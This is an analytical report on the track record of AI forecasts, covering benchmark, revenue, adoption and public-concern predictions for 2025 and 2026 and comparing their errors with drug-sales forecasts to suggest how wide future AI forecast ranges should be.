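Forecasts of AI have a much shorter record than forecasts of drugs, and nearly all the scores date from 2021 or later. Forecasters greatly underestimated what AI systems could do in 2021 and 2022 but came much closer for 2025. They also badly underestimated the revenue of AI companies, overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, and expected driverless cars years too soon.

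### The 2025 survey

The fullest single record of AI forecasts is a survey that asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They recruited people through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

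Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, reports that 73% of the forecasters had some experience of AI through work or study, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Because these forecasters were inclined to expect fast progress, their answers are a poor guide to what investors or economists expected.

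| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09 | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.76 | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.83 | 86% |
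| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.53 | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 3.2 | 73% |

The first five rows are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. Their forecast ratios have a spread of only 0.15, about an eighth of the Austrian drug figure. But a percentage score can't go above 100, so a forecast of 62% can't be more than 1.6 times too low. Comparing expected and actual gains gives a better idea of the error. Forecasters expected the best Cybench score to rise by 27 points, and it rose by 47.

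More than a third of the people who answered each question also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On most benchmarks, the ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should have. On revenue, 42% of them missed, about twice the 20% expected.

### Capability

Luck partly explains why the FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored about 24% on the test, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. Pooling the two groups gave 40%. Epoch AI later tested o3 itself and measured about 19%, so the second group had started from a figure that was somewhat too high.

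Forecasters made their largest error on Cybench, a hacking test, where their predictions were too low. AI Digest had told them that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. Some forecasters also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because doing so would bring them more scrutiny. Forecasters overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they expected companies to train their models specifically for such a popular test.

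Two of the outcomes are approximate. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran the model behind the RE-Bench outcome on only five of the seven problems.

AI Digest also asked forecasters how likely OpenAI was to raise its rating of its models' dangers in each of four areas. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both ratings. In April 2025 the company changed its rating system and dropped a third area, persuasion, so that question has no outcome. Forecasters gave a 30% chance of a higher rating in the fourth area, help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In May Binksmith and colleagues expected the new system to leave this question without an outcome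 too. But OpenAI raised its rating for biological and chemical weapons later in the year, and the final scoring counted that as a yes.

Forecasters had done much worse a few years earlier. Between 2021 and 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran contests to predict AI scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the actual scores fell in the far upper tail of the forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that AI experts were further off than the forecasters. It adds that in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, experts expected it would be years before AI could write a high-school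 history essay.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a larger test. From June to October 2022, it gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity and paid them for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

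| What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The chance of all four events happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' estimates and 8.6% by the experts'.

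Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far too optimistic about climate technology, although their forecasts for another new technology, made in the same months, were much too low. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million, giving forecast ratios of 32 and 60.

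Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was far better than the typical individual's but not demonstrably better than extending the trend. The institute points out that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours simple rules.

### The AI 2027 scenario

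In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI starts to automate its own development and becomes superhuman within three years. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

A pace of 100% would mean that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and a pace of 50% would mean they moved half as fast. One measure, SWE-bench Verified, fell far behind. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

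The total depends on how the group combined its 15 predictions. An equal average gives 75%, but seven of the predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The group preferred to average by category so that computing power counted only once, which gives the lower figure. Part of the grade also depends on correcting an error in the group's published graph of the length of coding task that AI systems can complete. That length grew at 66% of the pace on the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical forecast from the group's model at the time.

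In August 2026 the group regraded the scenario in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Some of that improvement comes from no longer counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had done badly.

### Early results for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave 25 January as the closing date. The survey's questions are about the end of the year, so there are no scores yet. A few other forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low.

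In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by how many hours it would take a human expert, and the record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast for December and 18 minutes below the experts'.

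The panel also forecast AI's progress in mathematics, in a survey of 277 experts that ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). They estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a $1 million award. Their estimates were 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, that its AI agents had found. Events with a 20% chance do happen, so this alone doesn't show that the experts were wrong. But their 20% covered more than four years, and the solution came about a year after the survey.

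Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the 2025 survey, has published the most detailed personal scorecard, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 Cotra chose ten tasks that AI couldn't yet do, and gave five of them about an 80% chance of being possible by the end of the year and the other five about 20%. If those probabilities are right, AI should be able to do about four of the first five tasks and one of the other five by then.

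By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI systems had clearly met two of the five easier milestones: playing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 maths olympiad. They had probably met a third, making a simple two-hour story game. Of the five harder milestones, they had arguably met only one, writing a publishable maths paper, and planning a 100-guest wedding was still far off. Cotra, who used two AI models to help with the scoring, judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than forecast. The software forecast went out of date fastest. Cotra had predicted that by December AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert 24 hours, up from just under five hours, but within two months called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

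### Revenue

The largest miss in AI Digest's 2025 survey was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

Part of the miss came from the starting figure. AI Digest told forecasters that the three companies were at about $4.7 billion, but the $3.6 billion in that total for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by December OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The effect of the old figure can be worked out roughly:

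1. **Growth in the forecast.** Going from $4.7 billion to $16 billion is growth of 3.4 times.
2. **The same growth from the right start.** $6.4 billion × 3.4 gives about $21.8 billion, which raises the forecast ratio from 0.53 to 0.72.
3. **Actual growth.** Going from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion is growth of about 4.8 times.

The total miss is 0.64 on the log scale. The old starting figure accounts for 0.31 of that, and growth that forecasters didn't expect accounts for the other 0.33. Epoch AI read 33 people's written explanations and thinks the starting figure matters a little less. Many of those people expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion would give only $19.2 billion.

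Most of the unexpected growth seems to have come from Anthropic. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 3.6-fold in a year to about $20 billion, close to the growth that the median forecast implied for all three companies. That leaves about $10 billion for the other two, up from about $1 billion combined at the start of the year.

Some forecasters may also have misread the question and given revenue for the whole year instead of December's revenue times 12, which is much higher when a company is growing this fast. Cotra at first suspected making this mistake, because the forecast of $17 billion was close to the three companies' total revenue for the year, but then decided that it had come from multiplying the starting figure by a growth rate. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and two clearly meant the full year.

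Two other forecasts for 2025 were closer. The AI 2027 scenario projected $18 billion of annualized revenue for its leading company, about 10% below OpenAI's actual figure of about $20 billion. The AI Futures Project published that forecast in April 2025, more than two months after the survey closed, and it covered only one company. In September 2024, OpenAI projected that it would take in $11.6 billion during 2025. If the three companies together took in about $17 billion, OpenAI took in no more than that, so its forecast was at most about a third too low.

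Not everyone underestimated revenue. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue reaching a rate of about $100 billion a year. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), one person's grading with help from an AI model, found revenue well behind that path in mid-2026. It put annual revenue that spring at $25 billion or more for OpenAI and $19 billion to $20 billion for Anthropic. It also found that investment in AI had run ahead of the essay's projections, and that Aschenbrenner was wrong to expect freely available models to fade, since the best of them were three to six months behind the leading companies' models.

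The outcomes for 2026 are harder to pin down. *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (Irish Times, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had earlier indicated annualized revenue of $70 billion for September. The company then told investors that the figure was almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters story. The earlier figure was higher because it counted sales through partner companies in full, as Anthropic does, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

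A forecast of $50 billion would therefore have been right by one count and 29% too low by the other. The two counts differ by a factor of 1.4, about the same size as the growth error in the 2025 survey. Cotra's forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion for the three companies combined, with a 60% chance of landing between $60 billion and $300 billion. It has the same problem, because any total that adds OpenAI's lower figure to Anthropic's mixes two kinds of accounting.

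### Adoption and driverless cars

Few forecasts of how many people would use AI have reached their target dates. The AI Futures Project predicted that in 2025 AI personal assistants would struggle to catch on, while specialised coding agents would begin to change programming. It graded both predictions as about right. For coding agents, it cites Anthropic's Claude Code, which by early September 2025 was bringing in more than $500 million a year and whose usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

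The clearest overestimates have been about driverless cars. In 2016 Ford promised that a car with no steering wheel or pedals would carry paying passengers in 2021. The same year John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk forecast that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

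Tesla had no driverless taxis in 2020, so the ratio of Musk's forecast to the actual number is infinite, as it was for the Welsh medicines that had no sales. Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

Driverless taxis became a real business a few years later. By 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. A 2016 forecast only that the public would be able to hail a driverless car by 2020 would have been right. Ford, Zimmer and Musk were wrong about scale, and all three had a commercial reason to sound optimistic.

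### Public concern

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. When the 2025 forecasting survey opened, about 0.4% gave answers that Gallup classes as the advancement of computers and technology. The forecasters' median for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%, depending on which months one averages. Some forecasters who gave much higher numbers expected job losses or safety fears to alarm the public.

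Small changes in this measure mean little. A typical Gallup poll interviews about 1,000 adults, so the rise from 0.4% to 0.6% is roughly two more people in each poll. A rise from 0.4% to the forecast 2% would have been about 16 more.

The forecast of public concern about AI was also the biggest error in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 regrading. The group wondered whether the poll it had used was a bad measure, because AI seemed to come up far more often than it had a year before. One reader objected that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, so they are badly placed to judge. The group agreed that, without other evidence, the poll deserves more trust than its own impression, but said that other signs, such as members of Congress talking about AI risks, might support that impression.

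### How few outcomes there are

The 2025 survey had 421 forecasters but only ten outcomes: the seven in the table and three ratings by OpenAI. All ten came within about a year. The benchmark scores also tend to rise together because one better model can raise the record on all of them, so a surprise such as o3 can make many forecasts wrong at once.

The other records add less than they seem to because their questions and forecasters overlap. Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament both included MATH. The survey and the AI 2027 scenario both included SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project helped write both the scenario and the survey. Lifland also decided how to score the survey, and so stayed off its public leaderboard, but three of Lifland's colleagues are on it, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Counting overlaps once, there are perhaps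 a dozen separate capability outcomes and one full year of AI company revenue.

The results so far are too few to show whose view of the longer future deserves more trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later (p = 0.39). For the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been by mid-2025 and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

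## Whether errors on drugs and products carry over to AI

So few AI forecasts have outcomes that anyone who wants to know how far wrong the next one could be has to borrow a record from another field, and drugs have the best one. The argument for borrowing it goes like this:

1. Forecasts for past launches of unprecedented products had errors of a known size.
2. AI products are unprecedented in the same way, so their forecasters lack the same information.
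3. AI forecasts should therefore miss by about as much.

### What the drug record covers

Almost all measurements of forecast error come from drugs. The Austrian forecasts had a spread of about 1.2, and most other drug samples fell between 0.9 and 1.5. The spread was nearly the same for innovative and follow-on drugs in Austria, so the figure of 1.2 reflects how hard it is to forecast any new drug, not just an unprecedented one. For products that create a new category, the evidence is companies' ratings of their own accuracy and a few famous misses.

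The drug studies also cover only products that reached the market. A forecast made during a drug's trials would have had to allow for the chance that the drug never went on sale. Some AI forecasts, such as Elon Musk's 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis within about a year, are also made before it is clear that the product will go on sale. A spread of 1.2 is too small for such forecasts.

Selection has a different effect on the AI forecasts that do have outcomes, making forecasters look pessimistic. Most of these forecasts are about OpenAI and Anthropic, which people watch because they grew so fast. Drug forecasters would look just as pessimistic if they were judged only by Keytruda and Ozempic.

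### How AI differs from a new drug

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but AI companies replace their products every few months, and new versions bring new uses. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared samples of conversations with Anthropic's Claude from different months. The share that involved searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% during 2025, probably because Anthropic added web search in March. The share in which people handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. Forecasters who assume that today's product will still be on sale in three years will tend to forecast too low. Nobody knows how fast the products will improve, so the spread of forecast errors is also wider than for drugs.

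The number of patients limits a forecast of a drug's sales, but AI has no equivalent. The value of all the work AI might do is so far above current sales that it barely limits a forecast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 at about $105 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world economy. Very large underestimates are therefore more likely for AI than for drugs.

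AI forecasts can also be wrong about prices, which AI companies can change at any time. The Austrian figures don't contain this error, because the researchers counted packs and each price was negotiated with the insurers. Appel and colleagues found that businesses using Claude through its programming interface seemed to care little about cost, and that their most common tasks tended to be the more expensive ones. If demand is that insensitive to price, an unexpected price cut would reduce revenue by almost the same proportion. A forecaster could then underestimate usage and overestimate revenue, as often happened with mobile phones.

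Early data should narrow the spread. An AI company can see how many people use a product on the day it launches, while the Austrian companies had to forecast three years of sales before the insurers had paid for any packs. Geenen and colleagues found that a few months of sales data removed most of the error in forecasts for Dutch cancer drugs. But outsiders get AI data later. People who answered the 2025 AI survey in December and January were working from an August figure for OpenAI's revenue. Usage data also go out of date when a rival releases a better model.

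AI forecasts can also affect their own outcomes. A high forecast for an AI company attracts money, which buys computing power for better models, which then earn more revenue, whereas a high sales forecast doesn't improve a drug. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If investors lost confidence in an AI company, it would have less money for computing power, and its revenue would fall short. This feedback makes large misses in both directions more likely.

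Finally, a payer can tolerate a spread of 1.2 because it buys many drugs. If it bought 100 drugs with equal forecasts and independent errors, the lognormal formula implies that the total would typically miss its expected value by only about 18%. AI as a whole is close to a single case, and errors on separate AI products aren't independent because many of the products run on the same few models. A company or government that bets heavily on an AI forecast therefore has few other bets to offset a miss, though this is no reason to expect a smaller or larger error on any one forecast.

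### Testing the transfer on AI revenue

The revenue forecast from the 2025 AI survey, $16 billion with a forecast ratio of 0.53, offers a simple test. Its place among the Austrian drug forecasts can be worked out from the fitted curve:

1. **The miss.** The natural log of 0.53 is −0.64.
2. **The distance from the centre.** The Austrian median of 1.33 has a log of 0.285, so the AI forecast lies 0.93 below the centre. Dividing by the spread of 1.2 gives 0.77 standard deviations.
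3. **The percentile.** In a bell curve, 22% of cases lie further below the centre than that.

The AI forecast would therefore have been at the 22nd percentile of the drug forecasts. This is close to the actual data, in which Kossmeier and colleagues found that 18.6% of the ratios were below 0.5. About one Austrian drug in five exceeded its company's forecast by at least this much, so the AI miss is unremarkable by comparison. It is also unremarkable next to most other drug samples.

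| Comparison | Median ratio | Spread | Percentile of the AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, all 102 drugs | 1.33 | 1.2 | 22nd |
| Austria, more innovative drugs | 1.84 | 1.15 | 14th |
| Austria, drugs in dynamic markets | 0.98 | 1.1 | 29th |
| McKinsey, first-year sales | 2.1 | 1.25 | 13th |
| Deloitte, first-year sales | 0.9 | 0.9 | 28th |
| Dutch cancer drugs with ten months of sales | About 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 2nd to 10th |

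But almost any outcome would have passed. The middle 95% of the Austrian curve covers forecast-to-outcome ratios from 0.13 to 14. For a $16 billion forecast, that means any outcome from about $1.1 billion to $126 billion. An outcome outside that range would have required the three companies to lose more than three-quarters of their revenue in a year or multiply it about twentyfold.

The result also fits other explanations. If AI forecasts had no bias and a spread of only 0.5, a ratio of 0.53 would be about 1.4 times as likely as it is under the Austrian curve. One result can't tell the two explanations apart. It would take eight or nine independent outcomes to tell a spread of 0.6 from one of 1.2 with reasonable confidence, and AI has one full year of revenue to score forecasts against.

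The last row of the table is the fairest comparison, and the AI forecast does look unusual there. The survey respondents were forecasting one year ahead for companies that already had billions in revenue, so their position was closer to that of the Dutch model after ten months of sales than to that of the Austrian companies. The Dutch forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 at that point, while the AI forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.9. With an up-to-date starting figure, the AI error would probably have been a factor of 1.4 to 1.6.

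Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that people predicted real-world effects less accurately than benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. A lack of good data also affects launch forecasts, which gives some support to the idea that the two kinds of error have a common cause.

The companies' own plans for 2026 provide a second, rougher test. Epoch AI cites reports to investors in which OpenAI budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times and Anthropic projected four times or less. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Lee put OpenAI's 2026 revenue target at $30 billion, up from more than $13 billion, and gave an 80% chance that both companies would meet their goals.

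OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $20 billion in December 2025 to almost $50 billion in September. At that pace it would take in $33 billion to $38 billion in 2026, for a forecast ratio of 0.8 to 0.9. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew twelvefold and the projection was fourfold at most, so the forecast ratio is about 0.33 or less. That would be around the 12th percentile on the Austrian curve. Anthropic may have been projecting a different measure, but its annualized revenue also grew ninefold in the first ten months of the year, from $9 billion to $81 billion.

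Two companies selling similar products in the same year missed by very different amounts, and the larger miss would be ordinary for a new drug. The three AI forecasts were all too low, whereas 61% of the Austrian forecasts were too high. Dividing the AI forecasts by 1.33, the correction implied by the Austrian data, would have made all three less accurate.

### Electricity, computers, the internet and solar power

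Drugs are only one possible reference class for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for another, which includes electricity and the internet. They argue that AI can transform society but is still subject to the usual delays, and that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention.

People have started using AI much faster than they started using electricity, personal computers or the internet. Appel and colleagues note that electricity reached American farm households more than 30 years after it reached cities. The first mass-market personal computer came out in 1981, and most American homes didn't have one for another 20 years. The internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. By 2025, 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, twice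 the share in 2023. A forecaster who assumed in 2023 that AI would spread as fast as the internet would have predicted that level of use about three years too late, and one who assumed it would spread as fast as the personal computer would have been further off.

The comparison somewhat favors AI, because a farm needed a power line and a household had to buy a computer, but anyone with a phone can try a chatbot. Someone who asks it one question a month may count as a user. Anthropic also sells AI, and its researchers wrote the report. They found that use was still concentrated, with people in Singapore using Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's working-age population and people in India 0.27 times as much. Forecasts that extrapolate from the keenest users to everyone else would be too high.

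None of these histories gives a distribution of forecast errors, because nobody kept a systematic record of predictions. Solar power and mobile phones at least have some published forecasts to check. The table shows what each history implies for an AI forecast of 100, in any unit.

| Reference class | Forecast ratio | Implied outcome for a forecast of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian drugs | Median 1.33, spread 1.2 | 75 (80% range 16 to 350) |
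| More innovative Austrian drugs | Median 1.84, spread 1.15 | 54 (80% range 12 to 240) |
| Dutch cancer drugs with ten months of sales | Median about 1, spread up to 0.5 | 100 (80% range 53 to 190) |
| World mobile subscribers, ITU forecast made in 1995 for 2000 | 0.35 | 285 |
| World solar capacity, IEA projection made in 2000 for 2020 | 0.025 | About 3,900 |
| Internet traffic, late-1990s belief about growth over three years | 91 or more | About 1 |

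The choice of reference class changes the answer far more than refining the arithmetic does. The drug records imply an outcome close to the forecast or somewhat below it, while the mobile and solar records imply one several times or dozens of times higher. But each of the three technology rows is a single famous forecasting error, so they can't show how often such errors happen.

Forecasters of solar power kept assuming that growth was about to level off, and You and Bye describe the same natural expectation about AI, that revenue growth will slow from tripling each year to doubling and then to 50%. So far that expectation has been wrong. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. But forecasts of internet traffic failed in the opposite way, and a forecaster can't tell from early data alone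 which case applies.

The best reference class can also depend on the question. Products with a sales record are the closest match for forecasting next year's revenue at an established AI company. New drugs are a better match for an AI product that isn't yet on sale. Electricity and computers are more informative about AI's effect on productivity or jobs, because businesses were often slow to reorganise their work around them.

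### What sets the pace of AI's effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI's effects will be limited more by how slowly people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years.

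If a medicine takes two years to discover and eight to test and approve, an AI that cut discovery time to nothing would shorten the wait by only a fifth, from ten years to eight. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard the eight years as fixed, and want researchers to ask whether testing could safely go faster. If they are right that slow steps like testing limit AI's effects, forecasts that go straight from capabilities to effects will predict those effects too early, as forecasts for driverless cars did. Past product launches would then be a reasonable guide to AI, because the same slow institutions delayed them.

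Appel and colleagues found some support for this among Anthropic's business customers. They got better results from Claude on complex work when they gave it the right background information, which for some firms could require a costly reorganisation of their data.

The opposing view is that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) sets out this view in three claims in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, the resulting feedback will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world far faster than electricity or the internet did. If so, past launches are a poor guide, because no drug has helped to invent its successor, and slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't hold back research inside a few AI companies.

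Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view, partly because people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. Those records are weak support, because forecasters' accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their views about the distant future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to unprecedented events. Another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, but that isn't evidence about whether the essay is right.

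The same RAND report describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which even partial automation of AI research speeds up further progress. In the model, AI could go from helping researchers slightly to replacing them in only a few years. The result depends heavily on how quickly AI can take over research tasks, which nobody knows, and no one has systematically replicated the model.

Direct evidence of such a speed-up is still limited. The AI Futures Project judged that the boost AI gave to AI research in 2025 lagged its own scenario, mainly because it had revised its estimate of how large the boost already was early that year. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has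 improved rapidly. OpenAI's solution to the fluid-flow problem is easy to check, since a computer can verify a proof. Some parts of AI research are also easy to check, so a large speed-up could come before AI can do the whole job.

The two views are less opposed than they sound, because a person can expect very capable AI soon and slow effects afterwards. In a 2023 survey cited in the RAND report, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey the year before, so neither is a firm estimate.

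The RAND report adds that if AI progress stalled, ordinary research on technological change, such as Farmer and Lafond's work on costs, would become more relevant than methods designed for forecasting human-level AI. So a forecaster has to judge how fast AI will improve before choosing the reference class meant to inform that judgement.

Revenue may help settle the question sooner than surveys will. You and Bye calculate that if the leading companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI reshapes the whole economy. They think the 2026 surge could be a temporary effect of coding agents becoming good enough for wide use, much as ChatGPT's launch increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled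 in the first three months of 2026, but rose by about a quarter between the end of July and the end of October, from $65 billion to $81 billion, which is still a pace of about 2.4 times a year. This slowdown fits a temporary surge, though one quarter can't rule out another surge when the next kind of product arrives.

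## How wide a forecast of AI adoption or impact should be

If AI forecasts err as the Austrian drug forecasts did, with a median forecast ratio of 1.33 and a spread of 1.2 on the natural log scale, the outcome will fall between 0.16 and 3.5 times the forecast in about 80% of cases. The range comes from dividing the forecast by 1.33 to correct for bias, then dividing and multiplying the result by 4.65, which is e^(1.28 × 1.2). Without the bias correction, the range is 0.22 to 4.65 times the forecast.

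If a company expects an AI product that isn't yet on sale to bring in $10 billion in its third year, the range is $1.6 billion to $35 billion. Once the product has been on sale for most of a year, the Dutch cancer drugs are a better guide. Forecast errors for those drugs had a spread of 0.5 or less and almost no bias, which would narrow the range for a similar forecast to about $5.3 billion to $19 billion.

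### A share that can't exceed 100%

Many forecasts of AI are about shares, such as the share of people who use it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports one from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The median expert forecast that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours at the end of 2030, as estimated by a later edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey or by a similar study.

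Multiplying an 18% forecast by 0.16 and 3.5 gives a range of 3% to 63%. That range is possible, but the method is suspect because it would give a 40% forecast an upper end of 140%.

Working with odds avoids the problem. The odds of a share are the share divided by what remains, so 18% has odds of 18 ÷ 82, or 0.22. A share of 50% has odds of 1, and 90% has odds of 9. Odds have no upper limit, so a forecaster can multiply them by any factor and still get a share below 100% when converting back:

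1. **Convert the forecast.** 0.18 ÷ 0.82 is 0.22.
2. **Correct for bias.** 0.22 ÷ 1.33 is 0.165.
3. **Apply the factor.** 0.165 ÷ 4.65 is 0.035, and 0.165 × 4.65 is 0.77.
4. **Convert back.** A share is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which gives 3% and 43%.

The low end barely changes, because odds and shares are almost equal when both are small. The high end drops from 63% to 43%. For a forecast of 40%, the range becomes 10% to 70%.

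The odds scale is a convenient choice, and nobody has checked whether forecasts of large shares are off by the same factor in odds as drug companies' forecasts are in packs.

### What has happened since the forecast

The range of 3% to 43% does not account for the share of work hours that AI already assists. That share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses data from the same survey. An outcome of 3% would mean the share had roughly halved. The fitted curve gives a 23% chance that the 2030 figure will be lower than today's, which is hard to believe.

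People seem to use AI more as they get used to it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that workers who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks.

One fix is to apply the error to the expected rise instead of the whole figure. Multiplying the 11.7-point rise from 6.3% to 18% by 0.16 and 3.5 gives 1.9 and 41 points. Adding these to 6.3% gives a range of 8% to 47%. This assumes that use won't fall, and that errors in forecasting a rise resemble errors in forecasting a new drug's sales.

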